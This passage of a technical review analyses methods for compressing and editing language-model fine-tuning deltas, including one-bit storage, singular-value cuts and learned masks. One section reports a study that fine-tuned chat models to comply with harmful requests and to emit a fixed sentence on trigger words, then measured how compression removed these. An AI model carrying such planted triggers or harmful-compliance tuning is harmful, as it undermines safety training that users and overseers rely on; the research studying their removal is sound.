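Liu and colleagues argue that the choice of tuning text matters little because there are so few scales and the aim is to match the fine-tuned model, whatever the text contains. The improvement on TruthfulQA partly supports this, since the tuning text was ordinary web pages. For a rare behaviour, tuning on two different kinds of text and comparing the results would still be worthwhile.

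An investigator should also report the result without tuning the scales, and tune the scales of a control with random signs on the same text. Tuned scales can strengthen some matrices and weaken others, which may be enough to restore part of a behaviour. If the control recovers much less of the behaviour, most of the recovery comes from the actual signs.

### Cancelling changes and exact zeros

One-bit storage can fail completely in the two-weight model. When both inputs equal x, the delta (3, −2) gives the correct output x. Its mean absolute value is 2.5, so the one-bit version is (2.5, −2.5), which outputs 0. The squared error is only 4% of the delta's squared length, but it removes the whole behaviour. Tuning the scale α can't help, because (α, −α) always outputs 0. One-bit storage leaves the shortest solution, (0.5, 0.5), unchanged. As with random pruning, a failure may therefore mean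 only that large inert changes no longer cancel.

Exact zeros cause another problem. BitDelta gives a zero entry the sign −1, so a weight that fine-tuning did not change decreases by α. In the two-weight model, this turns the delta (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which outputs 0. Giving zeros the sign +1 would produce (0.5, 0.5), which gives the correct output, but only because the other entry happens to be positive.

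One bit per weight can't represent zero, so unchanged weights are stored as false changes. This could matter for deltas computed from bf16 files. In the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, nearly half of the stored entries are zero. If the other entries followed a bell curve, these zeros would raise the error share from 36% to about 67%. The false changes would also all have the same sign, so their effects could add up on inputs that are mostly positive. Storing three values, −α, 0 and +α, would avoid the false changes but take slightly more space.

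### Magnitudes compared with signs

The Fisher form gives a rough estimate of how much magnitudes and signs matter. Assume that the size of an entry is unrelated to how sensitive the weight is and to how its effect combines with those of other entries. Replacing every size with the mean then adds errors that behave like independent noise. For bell-curve entries, with damage measured as for random pruning, this gives

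relative damage ≈ 0.36 / ρ_sign.

The same approach gives the damage from reversing a random fraction f of the signs, without rescaling. On average this shrinks the delta to 1 − 2f of its strength, and it also adds noise:

relative damage ≈ 4f² + 4f(1 − f) / ρ_sign.

| Change to the delta | Damage from lost strength | Damage from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every magnitude with the mean | 0 | 0.36 / ρ_sign |
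| Shuffle the magnitudes among the entries | 0 | 0.73 / ρ_sign |
| Reverse 10% of the signs | 4% | 0.36 / ρ_sign |
| Reverse 50% of the signs | 100% | 1 / ρ_sign |

Discarding all the magnitudes adds as much noise as reversing one sign in ten, though reversing signs also weakens the update. DARE would add the same noise if it kept 73% of the entries. Discarding the magnitudes should do about 2% damage to a delta with a ρ_sign of 18.4 and about 12% to one with a ρ_sign of 3.

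Experiments on Llama 3 8B Instruct broadly agree with this. Tang and colleagues kept the signs of the model's delta but replaced the magnitudes with random values that had the same mean, and the model performed about as well as it did with BitDelta's constant magnitudes. They also multiplied BitDelta's scale by various factors, and the original mean was close to the best on grade-school mathematics, TruthfulQA and a coding benchmark.

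Changing the mean magnitude changes the strength of the whole update, so any delta that does something useful should be sensitive to it. If every entry doubles, the delta overshoots the fine-tuned model by its full length, and the predicted damage is 100%. The researchers take this sensitivity as a sign that the mean is an especially important property of the magnitudes, but it is weak evidence about the magnitudes of individual entries.

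Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the individual magnitudes more directly in *On the Editability of Delta Parameters in Post-Trained Models*. In one experiment, they raised every magnitude to the power 0.5 or 1.5 and then restored the original mean. Scores on seven benchmarks changed by less than one point. But this is a mild test, because if the entries are normally distributed, the altered delta still has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 with the original.

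Shuffling the magnitudes is much more severe, since it lowers the cosine to about 0.64. Shuffling all of them hardly changed the score on a set of science questions. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell but stayed well above the base model's. The sizes of individual entries therefore carry some information that matters for mathematics, contrary to the assumption behind the formula.

How much the magnitudes matter can depend on the input. For example, the delta (3, −1, 2, −2) and its one-bit version (2, −2, 2, −2) both add 8 to the output on the input (1, −1, 1, −1). On the input (3, −1, 2, −2), which matches the delta, the original adds 18 and the one-bit version adds 16. For a long delta with bell-curve entries, the one-bit version would keep only 64% of the effect on a matching input. Ordinary gradient descent produces such cases, because one step on one example changes each row of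 a matrix in proportion to the input it received. One-bit storage could therefore weaken a model's response to inputs that resemble particular training examples more than its response to others.

Tang and colleagues (2024) kept some information about size by sorting the entries by magnitude into equal groups and giving each group its own mean. Mathematics accuracy rose with the number of groups, and with 16 it came close to that of the fine-tuned model. They count 16 groups as four bits per weight, but those bits only identify the group, and the sign takes a fifth. Even two groups would lower the error for entries that follow a bell curve from 36% to 14% of the squared length.

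The 2026 paper also reports that models can tolerate many reversed signs. Llama 3 8B Instruct still did reasonably well on grade-school mathematics with up to 60% of its delta's signs reversed, and an image model lost almost no performance on several tasks with 90% reversed. As in the 2024 paper, these experiments amplify the remaining entries to compensate, so the results are evidence that the signs are redundant, not that they are unimportant.

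### More bits for larger singular directions

*Delta-CoMe* (2024) gives more bits to the parts of a delta with larger singular values. It takes the singular value decomposition of each delta matrix, then rounds the singular vectors. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) describes one version that stores the vectors for the largest singular values with 8 bits per number, the next group with 3 and a further group with 2, and drops the rest.

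This order makes sense because the singular value multiplies any error in u or v. If two pieces have singular values of 8 and 1, the same rounding error in their vectors changes the matrix eight times as much in the first piece. Each extra bit roughly halves the rounding error, so the first piece needs about three more bits for the two errors in the matrix to be equal.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. BitDelta uses one bit per entry, and the same space could hold about 256 of the update's 4,096 singular components with each number stored at 8 bits. Storing each number at 3 bits instead would make room for about 683.

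*Delta-CoMe* reports nearly lossless performance on mathematics, code, chat and tasks that combine text with images, for models built on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. But its rule assumes that a larger singular value means a more important direction. *Enhancing Delta Compression in LLMs via SVD-based Quantization Error Minimization* (2025) criticizes this assumption as merely empirical and instead chooses the number of bits by minimizing the quantization error. This choice has a stronger mathematical justification, but a small error in the weights can still remove a behaviour, as the delta (3, −2) shows.

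Mixed precision can test whether a behaviour needs the precise values of a group of directions separately from whether it needs the directions at all, while deletion combines the two questions. If the behaviour survives when the group has only 2 bits, it doesn't need the precise values. It may still need the directions, and only dropping them would test that.

### Safety and other fine-tuned behaviours

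One-bit storage weakens some behaviours more than others. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, fine-tuned chat models on small datasets that taught them unwanted behaviour, then compressed the deltas with BitDelta. Fine-tuning made the Llama 2 models comply with harmful requests more often, and compression removed most of this increase. The reduction was much smaller for Mistral 7B in most tests.

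They also taught the models the harmless habit of beginning an answer with a fixed sentence whenever the prompt contained certain trigger words. In the longest run with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compression reduced the share of triggered prompts that produced the sentence from 95% to 9%. In the longest Mistral run, the share fell from 83% to 34%. That Mistral model had also learned to produce the sentence without the trigger, and compression only reduced this rate from 60% to 54%.

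General question answering declined less. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama 2 model on 2,000 ordinary instructions had raised its accuracy on trivia questions from 48.2% to 63.9%, and the one-bit version scored 57.6%. The one-bit version lost 40% of the gain but kept most of the total score because the base model could already answer many of the questions.

Liu, Sun and colleagues call the improvement in safety a "free lunch", but the base model in these experiments was already a safe chat model, so anything that weakened the delta would make the model safer. Their results therefore don't show that one-bit storage selectively removes harmful changes. When the base is a raw pretrained model, the delta contains the safety training, and weakening it could make the model less safe, a risk that Liu, Xiao and colleagues warn about in *BitDelta*.

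Compressing the whole fine-tuned model with two standard methods, one of which stores each weight in 8 bits, left the unwanted behaviours almost unchanged, so not every kind of compression removes them. But the comparison doesn't control for how much error each method adds to the delta, which could be much larger with one-bit storage. The scale tuning may also contribute to the removal. If the tuning text contains no trigger words, matching the fine-tuned model on that text doesn't directly encourage preserving its response to them.

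### Finding which signs matter

These experiments show that many fine-tuned models don't need the exact magnitudes of their weight changes, at least on common benchmarks. They don't show which signs matter for the behaviour, because a one-bit delta keeps all of them. It also increases the relative size of small changes, so if those changes were drift, compression would have amplified it. If the entries follow a bell curve, the smallest half hold about 7% of the squared length before compression and 50% after it.

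The arrangement of the signs is not a reliable guide either. Signs can look random even in a working network, so a random-looking pattern isn't evidence that a delta consists of drift. *Sign Lock-In* (Sakai and Ichikawa, 2026) studied the signs of whole weights in several kinds of network. The sign matrices had singular values like those of random ±1 matrices, and a small number of directions could not approximate them well. Sakai and Ichikawa attribute most of this randomness to initialization, because most weights keep their initial sign throughout training. A delta starts at zero and inherits no signs, so its signs may have more structure.

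Random-looking signs are hard to compress, which also explains the "one-bit wall" in *Sign Lock-In*, a limit on storing whole models with less than one bit per weight. Redundancy could allow a delta to pass this limit. Suppose we keep a random tenth of the signs, generate their positions from a known seed so that they take no space, and multiply the scale by ten. Under the same assumptions as before, the relative damage would be about 6.1/ρ_sign, compared with 9/ρ_sign for DARE with exact values. DARE does worse because it also amplifies the unusually large entries. For a delta with a ρ_sign of 474, storing a tenth of a bit per weight should do only about 1.3% damage, and almost any random choice of which signs to keep would work.

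A one-bit delta makes it easier to test a particular group of signs. All changes within a matrix have the same size, so a random group with the same number of entries in each matrix is also matched for size. An investigator can reverse the signs in the chosen group and compare the result with reversing many random groups. Reversing a random 1% of all signs should do little harm, with a predicted damage of 0.04% plus 0.04/ρ_sign. If reversing a chosen 1% removes the behaviour, those signs have an effect that their number and size can't explain. Reversing a change both removes it and adds its opposite, so the behaviour might still survive if the same entries were set to zero. A necessity test should therefore include both versions.

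## Keeping only the largest singular values

The singular value decomposition splits each delta matrix into directions ranked by strength, whereas pruning and one-bit storage treat it as a list of separate entries. An investigator can then keep the few strongest directions and delete the rest. This would separate the behaviour-relevant part from drift if training put the behaviour-relevant part into large singular values and drift into small ones. Abro and Tahir built a repair method on that assumption, and it worked well on their models. Altaf tested related edits on another model and found that choosing directions by a singular-value cutoff gave no benefit over shrinking the whole delta to the same size.

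### The singular values of pure noise

In the signal-plus-noise model described earlier, Abro and Tahir treat the noise in each delta matrix as independent random entries with standard deviation σ. Random-matrix theory predicts the singular values of such noise precisely. In a large matrix they follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, published in 1967, and for a matrix with m rows and n columns the largest is close to

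σ(√m + √n).

For a square matrix, this edge is 2σ√n. With n = 4,096 and σ = 0.0001, it is 0.0128. Noise of this kind almost never produces a singular value much above the edge, so a larger one indicates some structure. That structure can be a tiny part of the delta. In this example, a direction with a singular value of 0.02 would be well above the edge but hold only about 0.2% of the delta's squared length.

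### Where to cut

A direction above the edge isn't always worth keeping, because noise distorts it. Gavish and Donoho (2014) derived the cutoff that gives the smallest expected squared error in the recovered matrix. For a square matrix with one structured direction, let x be that direction's true singular value, in units of σ√n. If x is below 1, the noise hides the direction completely, and no singular value rises above the edge. If x is above 1, the delta has a singular value of x + 1/x. Keeping that direction leaves a squared error of 2 + 3/x², and deleting it leaves an error of x².

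| True value x | Observed value | Error if kept | Error if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 4.08 | 1.44 |
| √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.31 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 9 |

The two errors are equal at x = √3, where the observed value is 4/√3, or about 2.309. The best cut is therefore 2.309σ√n, somewhat above the edge.

An investigator doesn't know σ but can estimate it from the median singular value. If only a few directions are structured, the median comes from the noise, and for square noise it is about 0.808σ√n. Dividing 2.309 by 0.808 gives a cut of about 2.858 times the median. If the median is 0.010, the cut is 0.0286 and the noise edge is about 0.0248. The rule would then delete a direction with a singular value of 0.027 that noise alone would not have produced.

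The rule also deletes directions when the delta contains no noise. Suppose a delta has 1,000 singular values, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000, and all of them are needed. The median is about 0.002, so the cut is 0.0057 and the rule deletes more than 800 directions. The cut is optimal only if the signal-plus-noise model is right, and only for recovering the matrix, not for preserving behaviour.

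### DG-Hard

Abro and Tahir released their method, DG-Hard, in May 2026. It needs only the two checkpoints and handles one matrix at a time:

1. Subtract the base matrix from the fine-tuned matrix.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the difference.
3. Calculate the cut from the median singular value and the matrix's shape.
4. Set every singular value at or below the cut to zero.
5. Rebuild the delta from the remaining pieces and add it to the base matrix.

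The method applies to the embeddings as well as the attention and feed-forward matrices. Biases and normalization weights, which are lists rather than matrices, keep their fine-tuned values. The whole repair took at most three minutes on one GPU for models of 3 and 4 billion parameters.

In one feed-forward matrix of a fine-tuned Llama model, 30 of the 3,072 singular values were above the cut. Abro and Tahir compared the distribution of the rest with the Marchenko–Pastur law and reported a match of 94.0%, where 100% is perfect. This match is looser than it sounds. Independent noise should score about 99% here, even without its 30 largest directions, because the singular values of a large noise matrix hardly vary from one random draw to the next. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the directions were random, since singular values contain no information about direction.

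The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on each of seven tasks, producing 14 models. The tasks included medical questions, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to. Testing each model on nine held-out benchmarks gave the 126 results described earlier. Fine-tuning damaged performance in 30 of them, improved it in 55 and left it unchanged in 41. The worst damage was to the Qwen model trained on medical questions, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. DG-Hard raised it to 81.6%.

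The closest competitor was WiSE-FT, a method from 2022 that multiplies the whole delta by a single factor. Abro and Tahir used a factor of 0.5, which puts the resulting weights halfway between the base and fine-tuned weights.

| Measure | DG-Hard | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|
| Damage repaired | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Unchanged results that did not fall 3 points below the base model | 85.4% | 90.2% |
| Gains kept on improved benchmarks | 73.1% | 55.8% |
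| Score kept on the fine-tuning task | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Combined score | 83.3 | 76.4 |

The combined score uses harmonic means, which are low if any component is low. DG-Hard's advantage comes almost entirely from keeping more of the gains, since the difference in repaired damage is about the size of the reported uncertainty.

The advantage also depends on the model. A second score combines average held-out accuracy, as a fraction of the base model's, with accuracy on the fine-tuning task, as a fraction of the fine-tuned model's. On this score, DG-Hard won on six of the seven Qwen models and tied on the other. On the Llama models, WiSE-FT won on four, DG-Hard won on one, and they tied on two. But DG-Hard has the higher combined score over all the Llama results, at 83.2 against 80.1, so the winner on Llama depends on the choice of score.

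Some of the gains probably come from changes in how the model answers. The base Qwen model scored 50.6% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday common sense, while all seven fine-tuned Qwen models scored 85% to 88%, whatever their training task. Training on medical questions or yes/no reading questions is unlikely to teach the same common sense, but either could teach a model to pick an answer in the expected form. WiSE-FT lost much of this gain on two of the Qwen models, lowering their scores to about 60%, while DG-Hard kept them at 80% and 85%.

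Abro and Tahir also tested safety on six of the models. Training on the pronoun task lowered the Llama model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 88.0% to 75.5%, and DG-Hard raised it back to 84.0%. As with one-bit storage, this is weak evidence of a selective repair, since the base models were already safe. In the Qwen model trained on medical questions, however, DG-Hard lowered the refusal rate from 99.5% to 91.5%, below the base model's 95.0%.

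### Is it the directions or the size?

DG-Hard makes deltas much shorter. In the two models for which Abro and Tahir report the norm, the repaired delta had 31% and 19% of the original norm, or about 10% and 3% of the squared norm. To separate the effect of the directions from that of size, they compared edits meant to keep half the norm. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B trained on Winogrande, the pronoun task.

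| Model | Norm kept | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 93.0% | 86.4% | 50.6% | 63.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 100% | 57.1% | 63.1% | 87.3% | 89.7% |
| DG-Hard | 31% | 87.7% | 73.9% | 85.0% | 89.4% |
| Looser spectral cut | 50% | 90.3% | 75.3% | 87.1% | 89.3% |
| Whole delta halved | 50% | 91.1% | 81.7% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Largest entries only | 50% | 92.7% | 87.4% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
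| Random entries, not rescaled | 35% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 47.3% | 79.7% |

A few directions were enough for the fine-tuning task. DG-Hard kept the new skill with a tenth of the update's squared length, leaving those directions at the strength training had given them. Keeping the largest entries lost most of the skill even with a quarter of the squared length, so the choice of directions matters here. The random control is less useful because it kept only half as much squared length as the edits it was supposed to match.

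The evidence that the deleted directions caused the damage is much weaker. Every edit in the table, including random deletion, restored most of the lost arithmetic performance, and three of them restored more than either spectral cut. Reducing the delta's norm may therefore be enough to repair GSM8K performance, whichever directions one removes.

The looser cut also did better than the theoretically optimal one. It raised the combined score from 72.6 to 81.5 on this model, and from 79.5 to 90.4 on a Llama model trained on medical questions. Some directions that the signal-plus-noise model classifies as noise may therefore be useful. The best cut remains uncertain because these results cover only two models, with one training run of each.

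A further test on the same Qwen model applied the cut to only some of the matrices. Cutting only the attention matrices left the GSM8K score at 58.5%, while cutting only two of the three feed-forward matrices in each block raised it to 87.6%. This suggests that the improvement comes from cutting the feed-forward matrices, but that cut also removed about 39% of the delta's squared length, compared with about 7% for the attention cut.

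### Measures of rank

Several papers summarize a delta by its rank, roughly the number of directions it uses. Nearly every delta has full rank in the strict sense, so the papers use less strict measures. In October 2026, Altaf showed that these measures give very different results for the same matrices. The table compares an SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B with the difference between two random initializations of the model, with all values given as fractions of the maximum rank.

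| Measure | How it counts | SFT update | Random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the singular values, as shares of their sum | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | Directions needed for 90% of the squared length | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of squared length | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% |
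| Stable rank | Squared length divided by the largest squared singular value | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% |

The update's rank is almost the same as that of noise by the threshold count, but 4.5 times lower by stable rank. Both results can be right if the update has one strong direction and many weak ones. For example, if one singular value is 10 and 99 others are 1, the threshold count is 100, the maximum. The squared singular values sum to 199, and dividing by the largest of them, 100, gives a stable rank of about 2. The threshold count weights all 100 directions equally, whereas stable rank weights each by its squared singular value.

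Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. The threshold counts were 91% to 99% of full rank, but stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. The same update could therefore support calling fine-tuning either diffuse or concentrated, depending on the measure, and neither measure identifies which directions are necessary for the behaviour.

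A strong top direction isn't a sign of useful learning. The most concentrated update Altaf trained came from text whose words had been shuffled. In SmolLM2-360M, one direction held 21% of that update's squared length on average, compared with 8% for instruction training.

### Shrinking the tail or the whole update

Altaf also tested Timber, an edit proposed by Wu and colleagues in 2025. Timber calculates the entropy effective rank of a delta matrix, keeps that many of its largest directions at full strength and multiplies the rest by a factor such as 0.2. Because the effective rank of a delta is close to that of noise, Timber leaves most of the matrix unchanged. In Qwen3-0.6B, it kept 83% of the directions at full strength, and these held 98.9% of the delta's squared length.

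For comparison, Altaf tried a much lower cutoff based on stable rank. Altaf also scaled each matrix's whole update by a single factor, chosen to match the size of the stable-rank edit. These factors averaged 0.75. The unedited model solved 62.3% of the GSM8K test problems in a single attempt.

| Edit | Squared length left at full strength | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
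| Timber, tail × 0.2 | 98.9% | 0.0 | −0.8 to +0.8 |
| Timber, tail × 0.5 | 98.9% | +0.7 | 0.0 to +1.6 |
| Stable-rank cutoff, tail × 0.5 | 41.4% | +0.6 | −0.5 to +1.7 |
| Whole update × 0.75 | 0% | +3.4 | +2.4 to +4.5 |

Timber had no detectable effect, and shrinking every direction equally did better than either way of shrinking the tail. On this test, the gain seems to come from using a weaker update, not from protecting the strongest directions.

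The effect of deleting a tail depended on its size. On 300 problems, deleting Timber's tail changed accuracy by +0.5 points, well within the uncertainty. Deleting everything below the stable-rank cutoff, 59% of the squared length, lowered accuracy by 4.2 points (interval 1.4 to 6.9). Part of that loss came from unfinished answers, since the share of attempts with a final answer fell from 96.5% to 90.6%.

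Wu and colleagues reported that Timber raised this model's accuracy by 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Altaf measured a change of +0.9 points, with an interval of −2.1 to +4.0, and a change of −0.3 in a rerun with longer answers. The two studies used different prompts and length limits, so Altaf's test isn't an exact replication. Scaling the whole update lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, but the interval, −7.1 to +0.9, includes zero.

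These GPQA results are hard to interpret because the unedited model scored 25.9%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions, so it showed little skill for an edit to damage. The fall may partly reflect more unfinished answers, whose share rose from 3.5% to 8.7%. If the additional unfinished answers would otherwise have been guesses, they account for about 1.3 of the 3.1 points. The scaling was also stronger than on GSM8K because it had to match a stronger edit. I estimate from the shares in the table that the average factor was about two-thirds rather than 0.75. The two benchmarks therefore don't show that the same edit helps arithmetic and harms science.

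### The largest component after RLVR

Some work on RLVR keeps only one direction per matrix. Cai and colleagues (2025) reported that the largest singular component of the update gives nearly all of the improvement in reasoning. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, started from this result and asked whether the remaining components are just noise.

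In their first experiment, Ye and colleagues interrupted GRPO training every ten steps, reduced the accumulated delta to its largest component and continued from there. They trained a Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles and a Llama model on grade-school mathematics. Compared with ordinary runs, the interrupted runs earned clearly lower rewards during training but had only slightly lower test accuracy. Ye and colleagues conclude that the other components mainly help the model overfit its training questions. This explanation requires the model to see the same questions repeatedly. If most questions appear only once, the training reward already measures performance on new questions, and something else must explain why the interruptions lowered the reward more than the test accuracy.

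They then reduced the finished deltas of five released models to one component per matrix and tested the models' general skills. Scores fell in 16 of 20 comparisons, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. They infer that the smaller components preserve knowledge, safety and the ability to follow instructions.

However, Ye and colleagues also enlarge the top component until it is as long as the whole delta, to keep the size of the update constant. For example, if the component originally held 4% of the squared length, they multiply it by five. The lower scores could therefore come from losing the tail or from amplifying the top. They consider the amplification necessary because the top component would otherwise be too weak to have an effect. If so, the component isn't sufficient for the reasoning gain at its trained strength, and the finding that one direction is enough applies only to an enlarged copy of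 it.

Amplification seems to have caused much of the harm, judging by the results for one of the models. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B-R1 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be its base model.

| Benchmark | Base | After RLVR | Enlarged top component only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 78.7 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.6 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 45.0 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
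| Safety (SafetyBench) | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

On three of the four benchmarks, the reduced model is worse than the base model, which has none of the delta, so the tail can't be the source of the lost skills. Either the enlarged top component damages them, or the top component damages them at any strength and the tail normally compensates. Only on MMLU-Pro could the tail be contributing to a new gain. Testing the top component at its trained strength, the tail alone, and an equally enlarged second component would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports none of these tests.

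Ye and colleagues also take the shape of the spectrum as evidence that training produced the tail systematically. After a large first value and a quick initial drop, the singular values decline almost in a straight line. Noise has the same shape, so the straight line isn't evidence of structure in the tail, though the tail may well have some. In a large square matrix of independent random entries, the singular values a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up are 0.40, 0.81 and 1.27 times σ√n. These are almost evenly spaced, and the values rise more steeply near the top.

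Their theoretical argument is also incomplete. The gradient from a single token is a rank-one matrix, which they suggest supports the dominance of one direction in the final update. But a sum of many rank-one matrices can have full rank, and the per-token gradients in SFT are also rank-one.

### Why the results differ

| | Abro and Tahir | Altaf | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | SFT on one narrow task | Complete post-training of a released model | RLVR, with one exception |
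| Models edited | 3 and 4 billion parameters | 0.6 billion | 7 to 32 billion |
| Change to the tail | Deleted 90% and 97% of the squared length in two models | Shrank 1.1% or 59% of it | Deleted all but the top component, which they enlarged |
| What they scored | Damage repaired and gains kept | Accuracy on GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond | General skills |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in tail size. Timber's tail is so small that its failure has little bearing on DG-Hard, which removes most of the delta. The results on uniform scaling also conflict less than they appear to. In the size-matched test on Qwen3.5-4B, halving the whole delta gave a slightly higher GSM8K score than the looser spectral cut, but the spectral cut did better overall because it kept gains on other benchmarks. Altaf did not measure gains of that kind.

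The training stage may explain why the tail looks harmful in one paper and useful in another. Among the models that Ye and colleagues reduced, the exception had been trained with two rounds of SFT as well as reinforcement learning. When they kept only the enlarged top component, its safety score rose from 45.2 to 66.1 and both of its knowledge scores rose by more than six points. This fits the finding that the spectral tail of an SFT update can contain damage, but one model is weak evidence. All three papers are 2026 preprints, so other researchers have had little time to check them.

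### When small singular values matter

A small but consistent change can have a large effect. Suppose the square matrix from the first example, with n = 4,096 and σ = 0.0001, also contains a structured direction with singular value 0.006, input direction v and output direction u. Because this singular value is below σ√n = 0.0064, the direction leaves no visible trace among the singular values, and any spectral cut would lose it. Yet for an input of length 64 along v, it moves the output by 0.38 along u, while the noise typically moves it by only 0.0064, about a sixtieth as much. If later layers respond to u, this direction could determine the behaviour. Similar changes in 30 layers could add up to 30 times the effect, while independent noise would grow only about 5.5 times.

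Large singular values can also contain drift. For instance, weight decay shrinks each weight matrix most along its largest directions, and a spectral cut would keep that change. The strongest directions also vary between runs. In Altaf's SFT runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, two seeds shared only about a third of the space spanned by their 16 strongest output directions.

Rounding also adds a tail of small singular values. Storing weights near 0.02 in bf16 adds errors with a standard deviation of about 0.000035. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of such weights, those errors alone would produce singular values up to about 0.0045. These would look like the noise in the signal-plus-noise model, even though mini-batches did not cause them.

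Rounding may have affected the DG-Hard experiments. Abro and Tahir trained at a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and list the precision as "bfloat16/fp32 Adam", which doesn't make clear whether they kept fp32 master weights. In both models of their size comparison, keeping the largest 20% of the delta's entries preserved 100% of its norm. If the entries followed a bell curve, the largest 20% would preserve only about 81%. Unless the program rescaled the entries it kept, most of the others must have been close to zero, as they would be after training in bf16 alone. Counting the exact zeros in these deltas would settle the question.

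An investigator can test whether the tail is only noise by keeping the delta's largest singular values and their directions, and replacing the tail with a random matrix that has the same singular values. If the tail is only noise, the resulting model should match the original fine-tuned model, both on the new task and on the benchmarks that fine-tuning damaged. If the randomized tail causes new damage, the original tail was not interchangeable noise. Adding the original tail alone to the base model would then show whether it produces the side effects by itself.

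## Learning a mask over an update

Pruning and singular-value cuts select parts of a delta by a fixed rule, such as the size of an entry. An optimizer can instead select entries by their effect on the behaviour. It searches for a mask, with a zero or a one for each weight, that keeps the behaviour while applying as little of the delta as possible. Some masks keep the change to only one weight in 10,000. But the search is a kind of training, so when a small mask works, the search may have built the behaviour from the delta's entries instead of finding where fine-tuning had put it.

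### The procedure

1. Write the weights as θ₀ + m⊙Δ, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A mask m of zeros gives the base model, and a mask of ones gives the fine-tuned model.
2. Give each weight a trainable score Sᵢ and set mᵢ = σ(Sᵢ), which lies between 0 and 1.
3. Keep θ₀ and Δ fixed, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to minimize L(θ₀ + m⊙Δ) + λΣᵢmᵢ. Here L is the task loss, and λ is the price of including an entry.
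4. Round each mᵢ to 0 or 1.
5. Test the rounded model on held-out inputs.

The sigmoid σ is needed because gradient descent can't adjust a number that jumps between 0 and 1. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to weight i, the gradient with respect to its score is

(gᵢΔᵢ + λ) mᵢ(1 − mᵢ).

The score rises when gᵢΔᵢ is below −λ, meaning that applying more of the entry would reduce the loss by more than it would increase the penalty.

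Rounding a learned mask to zeros and ones can stop it from producing the target output. In the two-weight model with equal inputs x and a delta of (3, −2), the smallest mask that outputs x is (1/3, 0), which scales the first entry from 3 to 1. This mask rounds to (0, 0), which outputs 0. The only mask of zeros and ones that outputs x is (1, 1), which keeps the whole delta. Even before rounding, the smallest mask gave the first weight a value of 1, which fine-tuning never gave it. A score measured before rounding therefore doesn't show that the selected entries work at their trained values.

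### Grafting a ten-thousandth of the weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues introduced the method in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 tasks, such as classifying sentiment and judging whether one sentence implies another. They then copied, or grafted, selected fine-tuned weights into the base model.

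The search starts from the weights that moved furthest, about 0.001% of the total, and learns which weights to add or remove. It has no penalty on mask size, but the mask stays small because the search stops after 100 steps. The final masks contain at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500. The table shows averages for the larger training sets, which cover 12 of the tasks.

| Tasks | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, grafted | Same answer from both models | Calibration error, fine-tuned | Calibration error, grafted |
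|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 92.0% | 91.3% | 95.2% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Two sentences | 84.3% | 80.9% | 88.9% | 13.2 | 3.6 |

On each of these tasks, the graft kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. This somewhat overstates how much the graft preserved, because random guessing also gets some answers right. On a two-way question-answering task, the graft scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%, so the graft kept 96% of the accuracy but only 91% of the improvement over the 50% expected from guessing.

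Removing the rest of the delta also changed the model's behaviour. On the two-sentence tasks, about one answer in nine changed, and calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell sharply. Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that the graft is a purer form of the skill, with less overfitting to the training set. But a weaker update would probably also make the model less confident, so a fair comparison would scale the full delta down until its accuracy matches the graft's.

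Among very small masks, the learned ones did much better than random ones or ones that kept the largest weight changes. This finding depends on the optimizer. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, they found no small mask that worked well until they added a penalty during fine-tuning on the sum of the absolute weight changes.

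A likely reason is that SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a few weights with large gradients can move much further than the rest. Adam makes the step sizes more even, which spreads the change over many weights. Since developers usually train language models with Adam or AdamW, the 0.01% figure may not apply to most released models.

### Masks for different tasks

Panigrahi and colleagues also trained models on several tasks at once and learned one mask for each task. The masks were almost disjoint, though those for similar tasks overlapped more. Grafting the weights for some of the tasks gave a model that did well on those tasks and related ones but not on the others.

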